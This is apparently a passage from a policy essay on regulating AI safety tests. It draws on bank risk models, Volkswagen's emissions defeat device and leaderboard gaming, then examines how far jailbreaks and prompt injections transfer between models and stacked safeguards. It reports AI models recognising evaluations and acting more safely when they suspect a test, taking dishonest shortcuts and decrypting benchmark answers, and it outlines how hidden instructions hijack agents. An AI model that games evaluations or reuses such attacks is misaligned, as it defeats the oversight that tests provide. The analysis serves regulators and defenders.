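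As old cars without immobilizers were scrapped, thieves gradually lost the option of switching to them. Copies of an open model don't wear out, so the Dutch result probably overstates what a mandate on hosted services would achieve against people who want dangerous instructions. The passcode case is a closer warning about fraudsters who hijack other people's AI agents.

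## What regulated firms did when a test became compulsory

Hijackers, car thieves and fraudsters had to get past other people's safeguards. When the compulsory measure is a test, the firm being tested may be the one trying to beat it, and it knows its product better than any inspector does.

Regulators have good reasons to publish a test. Firms can prepare for it, outsiders can repeat it, and no firm can complain that a rival got an easier one. But a score is useful to a regulator only while it tracks something that matters, such as clean air or a solvent bank. Once a firm needs a good score to sell its product, it looks for the cheapest way to raise the score, which may not make the air cleaner or the bank safer. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

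A firm can tune its product to perform better on the test than in ordinary use. It can keep whatever the rule measures just below the threshold for stricter duties. Or it can sell a product that behaves differently during the test than afterwards. Meeting the wording of a rule while avoiding its purpose is called regulatory arbitrage. It can be legal, but hiding a product's normal behavior from the tester is often fraud.

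### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers default. Banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Under the older international rules, a corporate loan needed the same amount of capital no matter how safe the borrower was. The Basel II rules, which began in 2007, let a bank estimate each borrower's chance of default with its own models and hold less capital against safer borrowers. Supervisors had to approve every model.

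*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the result in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample chose to use their own models. These were the largest banks, and they moved their loans to the new rules in stages, as supervisors approved each model. Because of this, the study could compare different banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default within a year. When a firm borrowed from two of the 45 banks, one bank might already have moved its loan, so that its estimate determined how much capital it needed, while the other was still waiting to move its loan and reported an estimate that had no effect on its capital.

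The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower. If a bank with nothing at stake gave a borrower a 1% chance of default, a bank with capital at stake would have reported 0.71 to 0.78%. For a typical borrower, this reduced the required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%. The totals for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012 show the same pattern:

| | Estimate has no effect on capital | Estimate sets capital |
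|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 1.9 to 2.6% | 2.1 to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew the real risk. The financial crisis doesn't explain the gap either, since the same banks' other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital, an increase of 76%.

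Banks underreported risk most when they had the most to gain from it. Those with little capital above the legal minimum reported lower risks than better-funded banks did for the same firm in the same year. The gap was also larger where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

In 2009, banks' default estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than their estimates for loans granted the year before. Banks didn't significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when those loans moved to the new rules. Behn and colleagues think the models became less accurate because the banks' incentives had changed. For example, a loan officer who hears something worrying about a borrower has less reason to record it when doing so raises the bank's costs, so estimates can end up too low without anyone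 falsifying a number.

The large banks gained, increasing their lending by about 9% relative to banks that stayed under the old rules. The extra lending may also have had benefits that the study doesn't account for.

This case weakens the argument for letting each firm measure its own risk to avoid a shared target. German supervisors examined every model before a bank could use it, and the banks' risk estimates still came out too low. California's SB 53 lets developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which makes it closer to Basel II than to a public exam.

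### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

Car emissions tests have the opposite design. Everyone takes the same test, and its details are public. In the main US test, a car drives on rollers for 1,877 seconds, following a published speed profile that covers 11 miles. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, point out that publishing the conditions lets an independent party run the test fairly, but also lets a manufacturer program a car to recognize it. They took apart the engine software of Volkswagen's diesel cars and found that it worked roughly like this:

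1. When the engine starts, the software checks that temperatures and air pressure are within wide limits that almost any journey meets. If they are, it assumes that a test is under way.
2. It compares the distance covered so far with stored profiles of official tests. Later versions had ten profiles.
3. For three of the profiles, it also watches the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second rules those profiles out.
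4. Once the car has strayed from every profile, the software switches to its settings for normal driving and weakens the emission controls.

When the software could not determine whether a car was being tested, it defaulted to the low-emissions mode used for tests. It would therefore rarely misclassify a test as an ordinary drive, and the opposite error caused Volkswagen no trouble.

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while the third mostly stayed within the limit. In the laboratory, the first two emitted about half the limit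 or less, so the first car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the first two cars as Volkswagens.

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with this kind of software in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. The cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The agency issued its first notice of violation in September 2015, so the software had gone undetected for about six years. Volkswagen agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement in 2016. In January 2017 it separately agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, along with $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

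Other carmakers seem to have done similar things. Contag and colleagues found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X, and strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had written the code for both companies. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the road tests in California, later reviewed 1,400 government tests of European diesel cars built before road testing became part of approval there. It judged the emissions suspicious in 85% of tests on the older generation of cars and 77% on the newer one. Some of those results may have innocent explanations, but a compulsory test creates a market for ways to beat it, and one supplier can serve several companies.

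### Tuning AI models to a leaderboard

AI developers have not yet had to pass a compulsory safety test like the one for diesel cars, but they have competed for years on public rankings. One of the best known is Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A high ranking brings publicity, and companies would, if anything, do more to pass a test that decided whether they could release a model.

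*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million of these comparisons and found that a few large companies could enter many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

Picking the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error and due to chance, but a company that can withdraw scores can keep only the higher one.

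The same trick would be more serious in a pass-or-fail safety test. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 27 versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%.

Developers can also train on the kinds of requests that the leaderboard's visitors make. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. The team discloses that most of its members worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their complaints of unfair treatment therefore warrant some caution, though the affiliation matters less for the experiment with identical copies.

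"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposes that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A regulator should copy both rules, which, unlike most remedies for gaming, make scores easier to compare.

### Staying below a legal threshold

A company could avoid SB 53's main duties by training its models with slightly less computing than the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

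Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had deliberately kept a model below the compute limit. Economists who study tax thresholds look for an unusual number of people reporting incomes just below the threshold, but too few companies train models of this size for such a pattern to mean much. A company might train a model slightly below the limit because of its budget. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so a company can end up below the limit without trying.

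For the biggest developers, a weaker model would probably lose more in sales than it would save in SB 53 paperwork. That could change if Congress passed one of the bills that require approval before release, because staying below the threshold could then save months. According to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, California has to decide early which companies the rules should cover. A threshold based on measured capability would be harder to avoid by adjusting a model's size, but it would give developers a reason to make their models score badly on the test.

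### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen needed engineers to write its test detector, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. This can happen because its training data includes a lot about how people test AI and because many test scenarios look contrived. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Much of the evidence that models can recognize tests comes from their developers. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios that tempt a model into crimes such as blackmail. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that the model had often said it was being tested, so it didn't trust the results to represent real situations. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5. The model didn't always mention this awareness,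 so a tester who reads only its words will miss some cases.

Models from several companies can reportedly tell when they are being tested. In June 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lab Neo Research had found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months. In early December, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell too, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

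The latest detailed figures come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the transcript of each simulated test, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant both that the tested model privately treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice it made.

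| Model | Share of test transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong. Its main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The 43% isn't the share of tests that the model recognized, which could be higher because a model that noticed a test and carried on as usual would score below 6.

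For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects". A small outside experiment suggests that the effects may have grown. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so this result and the 43% describe the same system.

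The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test also isn't the same as letting it notice. But if both results hold up, they matter a good deal for a regulator. Suppose a model misbehaves 34% of the time when it suspects nothing and 7% when it suspects a test, and suspects a test in 43% of trials. The test would then record 0.43 × 7% + 0.57 × 34%, or about 22%, which is two thirds of the real rate. If later versions suspected a test 90% of the time, the recorded rate would fall to about 10%, and the model would seem to have become much safer when it had only become better at recognizing tests. (This mixes numbers from two quite different experiments, so it is only an illustration.)

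A model's awareness that it is being tested would do no harm if the model behaved the same way whether or not it thought so. Anthropic asks for this in its guidelines for Claude, and suggests that the model act as if the consequences may be real. Measuring how much behavior changes when a model thinks it is being tested is therefore more useful than measuring awareness alone, and a regulator could require developers to report that change.

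### What the remedies cost in comparability

Secret test questions keep a model from memorizing the answers but do less to prevent other kinds of tuning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write new requests every day, yet *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may still overfit to the formats and subjects popular there. The answers also have to stay off the internet, even in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which public benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

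Secret test questions make scores harder to compare. Suppose two developers each get their own 200 secret questions, and each model has a 5% chance of failing any question. About 30% of the time, their failure rates will differ by 2.5 percentage points or more by chance. More questions would shrink this error. Giving both developers the same questions on the same day would make the test equally hard for both, but those questions would be less secret the next time. Outsiders also can't repeat a secret test, so they have to trust whoever runs it. FAR.AI accepted some of these drawbacks when it withheld details of its successful jailbreaks.

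A related proposal, from *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026), is that developers filter descriptions of specific tests and monitoring methods out of their training data. This might make tests harder for models to recognize, but the argument so far rests mostly on intuition. If only some developers did it, their models might also score worse than equally safe models that could recognize the test.

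Changing the evaluators regularly would make it harder for a developer to learn one team's habits or become too friendly with it. Banking offers some indirect support. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) found that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits how far banks can exploit their discretion. AI test results, though, depend heavily on the testers' skill, so if a new team finds half as many jailbreaks, the model may have improved or the team may be worse. The regulator can check by having the old and new teams test the same model once, which means paying for two tests. It should also assign the teams itself, since developers would have reason to pick lenient ones.

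Checks after release are the closest equivalent to driving the car on the road. A regulator could compare samples of real conversations, or records of what AI agents did, with the test results. Differing conditions make this comparison difficult. A service used mainly by programmers will show different problems from one used mainly by schoolchildren, even if the models are equally safe. Daniel Carder, one of the West Virginia engineers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that an absolute comparison between road and laboratory results wasn't possible because the United States had no standard for road tests of such cars. Checks on real use also find problems only after people have been exposed to them, and may miss rare but catastrophic behavior.

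The engineers could measure exhaust without Volkswagen's help. An outsider can send requests to an AI model, but normally can't see other people's conversations or the internal activity of a model that only its developer hosts. Verification would therefore require the developer to grant access. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Incident reports would help, but they cover only what went wrong. To find out whether a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, inspectors would also need records of ordinary use.

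They could also look inside the model. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software and found potential test detectors in 406, without driving a car. Anthropic's readings of internal activity are a step in the same direction, though they are far harder to interpret than engine code. Companies may also use different tools and judges, so another developer's 20% would not necessarily be better than Anthropic's 43%.

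A regulator could preserve some comparability by giving every developer the same simple public test, and use secret questions and records of real use to check whether the public scores can be trusted. Behn and colleagues similarly recommend simpler rules for banks, such as a leverage ratio, which sets a minimum amount of capital without relying on the bank's own estimates of risk. A model that does much better on the public test than on the secret questions has probably been tuned to the public test. The gap between laboratory and road emissions exposed Volkswagen in the same way.

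## Whether an attack on one AI safeguard works on others

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks tailored to each target beat most of 12 published AI defenses more than 90% of the time. A determined attacker can therefore probably break almost any single safeguard. The benefit of requiring a variety of safeguards depends on how often an attack that breaks one also works on others.

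### A contest that reran the winning attacks

The most useful measurements come from a public contest that Gray Swan ran with support from the British government's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email, a web page or a code file. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent also had to give no sign of the action in its final message to the user.

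In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. About 1 in 200 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to beat, and about 1 in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest.

The organizers then chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each one once on every model, except that they didn't run image-based attacks on models that can't read images.

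| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 12% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on 44 to 81% of tries against other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The organizers were willing to publish 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL because none had worked on a closed model.

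Dziemian and colleagues think that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting something basic about how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for weaker models. Some attacks worked widely with hardly any changes. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

An earlier Gray Swan contest, with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts, showed the same pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks on the more robust models also worked on the less robust ones, and that models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. One attack made three of Google's Gemini models break their rules in 45 to 58% of the scenarios tested, and a Cohere model and a Meta model in 33%. The paper warns of "correlated failures across different AI systems".

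### Strong safeguards next to weak ones

The attacker's break-even calculation used a single transfer rate, t, for every pair of designs. In the contest, the rate depended heavily on which of the two safeguards the attack was developed against. Attacks developed against the strongest safeguard may also defeat weaker ones, but those developed against a weak safeguard transfer much less.

This makes variety less useful when the safeguards are unequal. In the earlier example, an attacker spent $600,000 to break a design that protected twenty services worth $50,000 each. Suppose ten services now use that design and ten use a weaker one, and that 60% of attacks on the strong design also work on the weak one. Breaking the strong design then yields an average of $500,000 × 1.6 = $800,000, which is a fifth less than before but still more than the attack costs. An attacker who needs to break only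 one service can now choose the weaker design.

The low rate at which attacks on weak safeguards work on strong ones benefits anyone who improves a safeguard. Most tricks that circulate because they work on careless services will probably fail against a strong safeguard, so attackers have to develop new ones, which is what a common minimum is supposed to make them do.

The contest is weaker evidence than its size suggests. With only 44 attacks, a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and more if several attacks were variations on one idea. Participants could also reuse ideas across models, so some may have refined an attack on weaker models before trying it on Claude Opus 4.5. Such an attack would work on those weaker models too. The high rates would then show that only broadly effective attacks beat the strongest model, not that attacks developed against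 the strongest model work on the others.

Running each attack only once also makes the results harder to interpret, because many attacks failed when the organizers reran them on the model they had originally beaten. If an attack works only about half the time on its original model, a 44% success rate on another model means it has lost very little of its effectiveness. Most importantly for a rule about classifiers, the organizers asked companies to switch off their safety filters, so the contest measured what models had learned in training and did not test whether attacks transfer between filters.

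### Why similar models share weaknesses

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) looked for a way to predict which attacks would transfer from one model to another. The study tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 adversarial inputs, made by applying 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every input ten times, and another model scored how harmful and useful each answer was.

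They measured how similar two models are without using any harmful text:

1. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers as it reads. Angell and colleagues recorded these numbers for 10,000 harmless prompts.
2. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose numbers were closest to it in that model. These are its neighbors.
3. They compared the neighbors in the two models. The similarity score is the number of neighbor pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one.

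If 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbors are the same in both models, the score is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Scores above 0.5 were rare.

An attack that worked well on one model was more likely to work on another if the two models were similar. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity does not guarantee protection. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

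That alone doesn't prove that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues made each of three models more similar to a model from another family by training it to imitate that model's harmless answers. They also trained each imitator on refusals it had written itself, so that it would keep its ability to refuse. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 (about 44 shared neighbors in 100) to 0.42 (about 59). In all three pairs, attacks on the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated.

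The imitator was not trained on any of the original's responses to harmful requests. To explain the result, Angell and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks exploit the way a model represents text in general, as well as gaps in its safety training. Harmless answers carry information about that representation, so a model that learns to copy them also becomes more likely to share the original's weaknesses. If this is right, keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than one might hope, since any customer can collect harmless answers.

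Angell and colleagues conclude that safeguards trained into a model aren't enough and recommend adding separate classifiers. That makes sense given their results, but they didn't test whether attacks also transfer between classifiers.

Developers often train new models on the answers of leading ones for ordinary commercial reasons, and this may create shared weaknesses without any mandate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, whose experiment with digit-reading models found this effect, also tested language models. They counted how many different attacks it took to break every model in a group:

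| Group | Before shared training | After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Some of this decline may be because the models became easier to break individually. But in a separate group of ten small models, the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' individual robustness fell by only about 5%, so the shared training seems to have done more than weaken each model individually.

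### Copies of the same model

A regulator might hope to get variety more cheaply by having each service train its own version of one safeguard. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this with unusual care. The researchers started with 75 small models, trained from scratch in three separate runs on each of 25 collections of text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, to produce 150 models.

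They looked for prompts that got past a model at least nine times in ten, and checked whether those prompts were equally reliable on another model:

| How the other model was made | Share of prompts that were also reliable |
|---|---|
| Same starting model, safety examples in a different order | 75% |
| New training run on the same text | 61% |
| New training run on different text | 59% |

In Chang and colleagues' comparison, starting from scratch changed the weaknesses more than changing the text did. If the same holds for classifiers, services that start from one base model and only reorder its safety training would gain very little variety. Services that used different safety examples might gain more, but the comparison didn't measure that.

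Even the 61% overstates how much the difference between training runs would matter to a patient attacker. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a new run on the same text. The second model failed on them 93% as often as the first. Many prompts that are no longer reliable still work some of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can retry.

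But the models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and the experiment counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer was useless. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, replayed attacks across four generations of Google's Gemma models, and only 1.4 to 7.9% produced a harmful answer on another generation. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16.

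Mitra's figures of 1.4 to 7.9% probably understate transfer in the sense used here, because they include attacks that had failed on their original target. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 3 itself 33.7% of the time and on Gemma 4 only 2.4% of the time. If every attack that worked on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, about 7% of the attacks that succeeded on Gemma 3 transferred. The same calculation gives 38% or more for attacks developed against Gemma 4 and replayed on Gemma 1. Both results are upper limits, but they show that Mitra's figures could be far too low.

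### Attacks that stay with one target

The clearest example of low transfer comes from guard models, which check images and text before an AI system answers. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that make a guard model refuse harmless requests. The attacker alters an ordinary photo too slightly for people to notice and puts it online. When someone later includes the photo in a request, the guard model wrongly labels the request unsafe.

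Shi and colleagues built attacks against four guard models and tried each attack on all four. The attacks succeeded 75.6 to 85.9% of the time on the model they were built for and 0.7 to 3.7% of the time on the others.

If every service used the same one of these guard models, an attacker could disrupt them all with the same photos. If two guard models were equally common, the photos would disrupt little more than half of the services. In the $600,000 example, even a transfer rate of 3.7% would yield the attacker only $518,500, so the attack would lose money. Using different guard models works well here, at least against attackers like those Shi and colleagues imagined, who might be competitors wanting their own guard models to keep working. An attacker who wanted to disrupt several guard models could design an image to work against all of them, but this experiment didn't test that.

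Similar attacks on driving software also transferred poorly. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested image alterations on four models that plan a car's route, and found almost no transfer between models with different architectures but some within one family.

Prompts written to attack one language model can also get past text filters. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) took prompts written against Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on four popular safety classifiers, two from Meta and two from OpenAI. On average, about 82% got through. Some might have passed because the classifiers were weak, since a classifier that misses many harmful requests will also miss ones written for a different target. This distinction matters more to a regulator than to an attacker, because a regulator could fix a weak classifier without worrying about the variety of safeguards in use.

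### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of attack. The attacks in Gray Swan's contest were mostly written in language that people can read, and every major model learns to follow instructions in that language. An argument that works on one model can work on another for much the same reason. The image attacks relied on tiny changes tuned to the internal calculations of one guard model, which differ from those of other models.

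This distinction isn't a reliable rule, because some attacks that a computer generates by trial and error also transfer between text models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) found that attacks from one such method transferred well from most large models to most small ones. It proposes using this transfer for defense by having a small model read each request first, so that unusual behavior in that model can warn the service before the large one answers. This depends on the small model reacting differently to attacks and ordinary requests.

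Whether safeguards share components also affects whether an attack on one works on another. Shi and colleagues attribute their low rates to the guard models' different image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) found that classifiers for abusive text shared weaknesses when they were built from the same base model. They built four classifiers from two base models, BERT and RoBERTa, and two collections of examples. Both BERT classifiers had their worst weakness in the same small internal component, although they had learned from different examples. The two RoBERTa classifiers also shared a weak component, in a different place from BERT's.

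Switching off that one component restored 24 to 70 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't report how often attacks transferred, but their result suggests that two companies' classifiers could share a weakness even if they have different names and training data. A regulator who wanted safeguards with different weaknesses would have to ask which base model each product uses.

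A shared developer is a less dependable sign that an attack will work on both models. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the weak spots of five models. The overlap between pairs of models, calculated like Angell's similarity score, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. If two models have the same number of weak spots, those scores mean that 65 to 82% of one model's weak spots also appear in the other. The lowest score was between two of Anthropic's Claude models, and the highest was between Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Llama and Mistral may have overlapped more because they had more weak spots.

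Attacks on models and attacks on classifiers also have different requirements. An attacker who wants useful help from a model has to make it answer and keep it capable enough to answer well. In Mitra's results, attacks often got an answer but not a good one. To get past a classifier, an attacker only has to avoid detection. This difference may partly explain why the text prompts passed classifiers so often, and it makes transfer rates between models a poor guide to transfer rates between filters. A real service may use both kinds of safeguard, in which case an attacker has to beat them together.

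### Which side of the break-even point

In the $600,000 example, two designs made the attack unprofitable only if t was below 0.2. The measurements fall both above and below 0.2. *JailBound* (2026) also measured transfer, by trying attacks developed against a Qwen model on a range of other models. Transfer was lowest to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, higher to Google's Gemini, and highest to the rest.

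| Measurement | Rate | Compared with 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, tried on other models | 44–81% | Above |
| Contest attacks on Qwen3 VL, tried on weaker models | 25–64% | Above |
| Contest attacks on Qwen3 VL, tried on Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | Below |
| Small models from separate training runs on the same text | 61% | Above |
| *JailBound*'s attacks on one Qwen model, tried on other Qwen and Llama models | 24–50% | Above |
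| Prompts written for a language model, tried on four text classifiers | 82% | Above |
| Gemma attacks, tried on other generations | 1.4–7.9% | Below, though perhaps not for every pair after correction |
| False-refusal attacks on image guard models | 0.7–3.7% | Below |

Most of the rates measured on text are above 0.2, so two designs would not have been enough in the example. Four designs would be enough for rates below 0.47, which include most of those in *JailBound*. But several of the other rates are above 0.6, where no number of designs is enough.

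These rates are only rough proxies for t. The threshold of 0.2 comes from invented costs and prizes, so a measurement just above or below it means little. Nearly all the measurements concern models without filters, and the one on text classifiers started from attacks on a language model. None compares two classifiers that a government might realistically require. The experiments also define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while the strictest requires a harmful action to be both completed and concealed.

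Real attackers also try more than once. If a second safeguard blocks 95% of the attacks that beat the first, an attacker with 14 such attacks has about a 51% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attacks succeed or fail independently. Small changes to a failed attack could raise that chance further. The measured rates are therefore likely to understate t for someone with many attacks to try.

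A regulator considering two classifiers could measure t for that pair. Testers would break each classifier separately, try every successful attack on the other, and record the results for each direction. They would have to repeat the test whenever a supplier rebuilt its classifier from scratch. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the attack method that worked best on one model was still the best after a new training run in only 27% of comparisons.

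## Whether different safeguards fail separately

Transfer rates matter to an attacker who wants to break many services, each with its own safeguard. When one service stacks several safeguards, a single request has to get past all of them. Companies usually justify stacking by multiplying miss rates, as in the earlier example of two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and together miss 1%. That calculation is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, so that a harmful request that gets past the first is no more likely than other harmful requests to get past the second.

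### What correlation does to two layers

Suppose both layers see the same requests, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful requests that each one misses. The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same requests. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones, the formula gives these results:

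| Correlation | Harmful requests that both layers miss | Harmless requests that at least one layer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second layer still stops about a third of what the first one lets through, but the pair misses more than six times as much as it would if the layers failed independently. Correlation helps with harmless requests, because a stack usually refuses a request if any layer flags it, so layers that flag the same harmless requests refuse fewer of them overall. The two correlations can differ, so the best pair of layers would miss different harmful requests but refuse the same harmless ones.

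A small correlation between failures matters more when failures are rare. If each of two layers misses one request in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss about one request in a million. A correlation of 0.2 raises that to about one in 5,000.

Two layers can have correlated failures even if they share no parts or training data, because some harmful requests are hard for any layer to catch. Suppose one harmful request in ten is hard, and each layer misses 80% of the hard ones and about 2% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 10% overall. Even if chance alone decides which hard requests each layer misses, both layers will miss 6.4% of all harmful requests (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8), plus a negligible share of the easy ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) credits this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied software that separate teams had written to do the same job.

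### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers once hoped that the teams would produce different bugs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

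Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, they ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

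Even weakly correlated failures can coincide far more often than independent ones would. In one pair, a program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 of a million tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine failed 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two tests. They failed together on 325, although the correlation between their failures was only about 0.22.

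About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This comparison works in exact mathematics but sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers.

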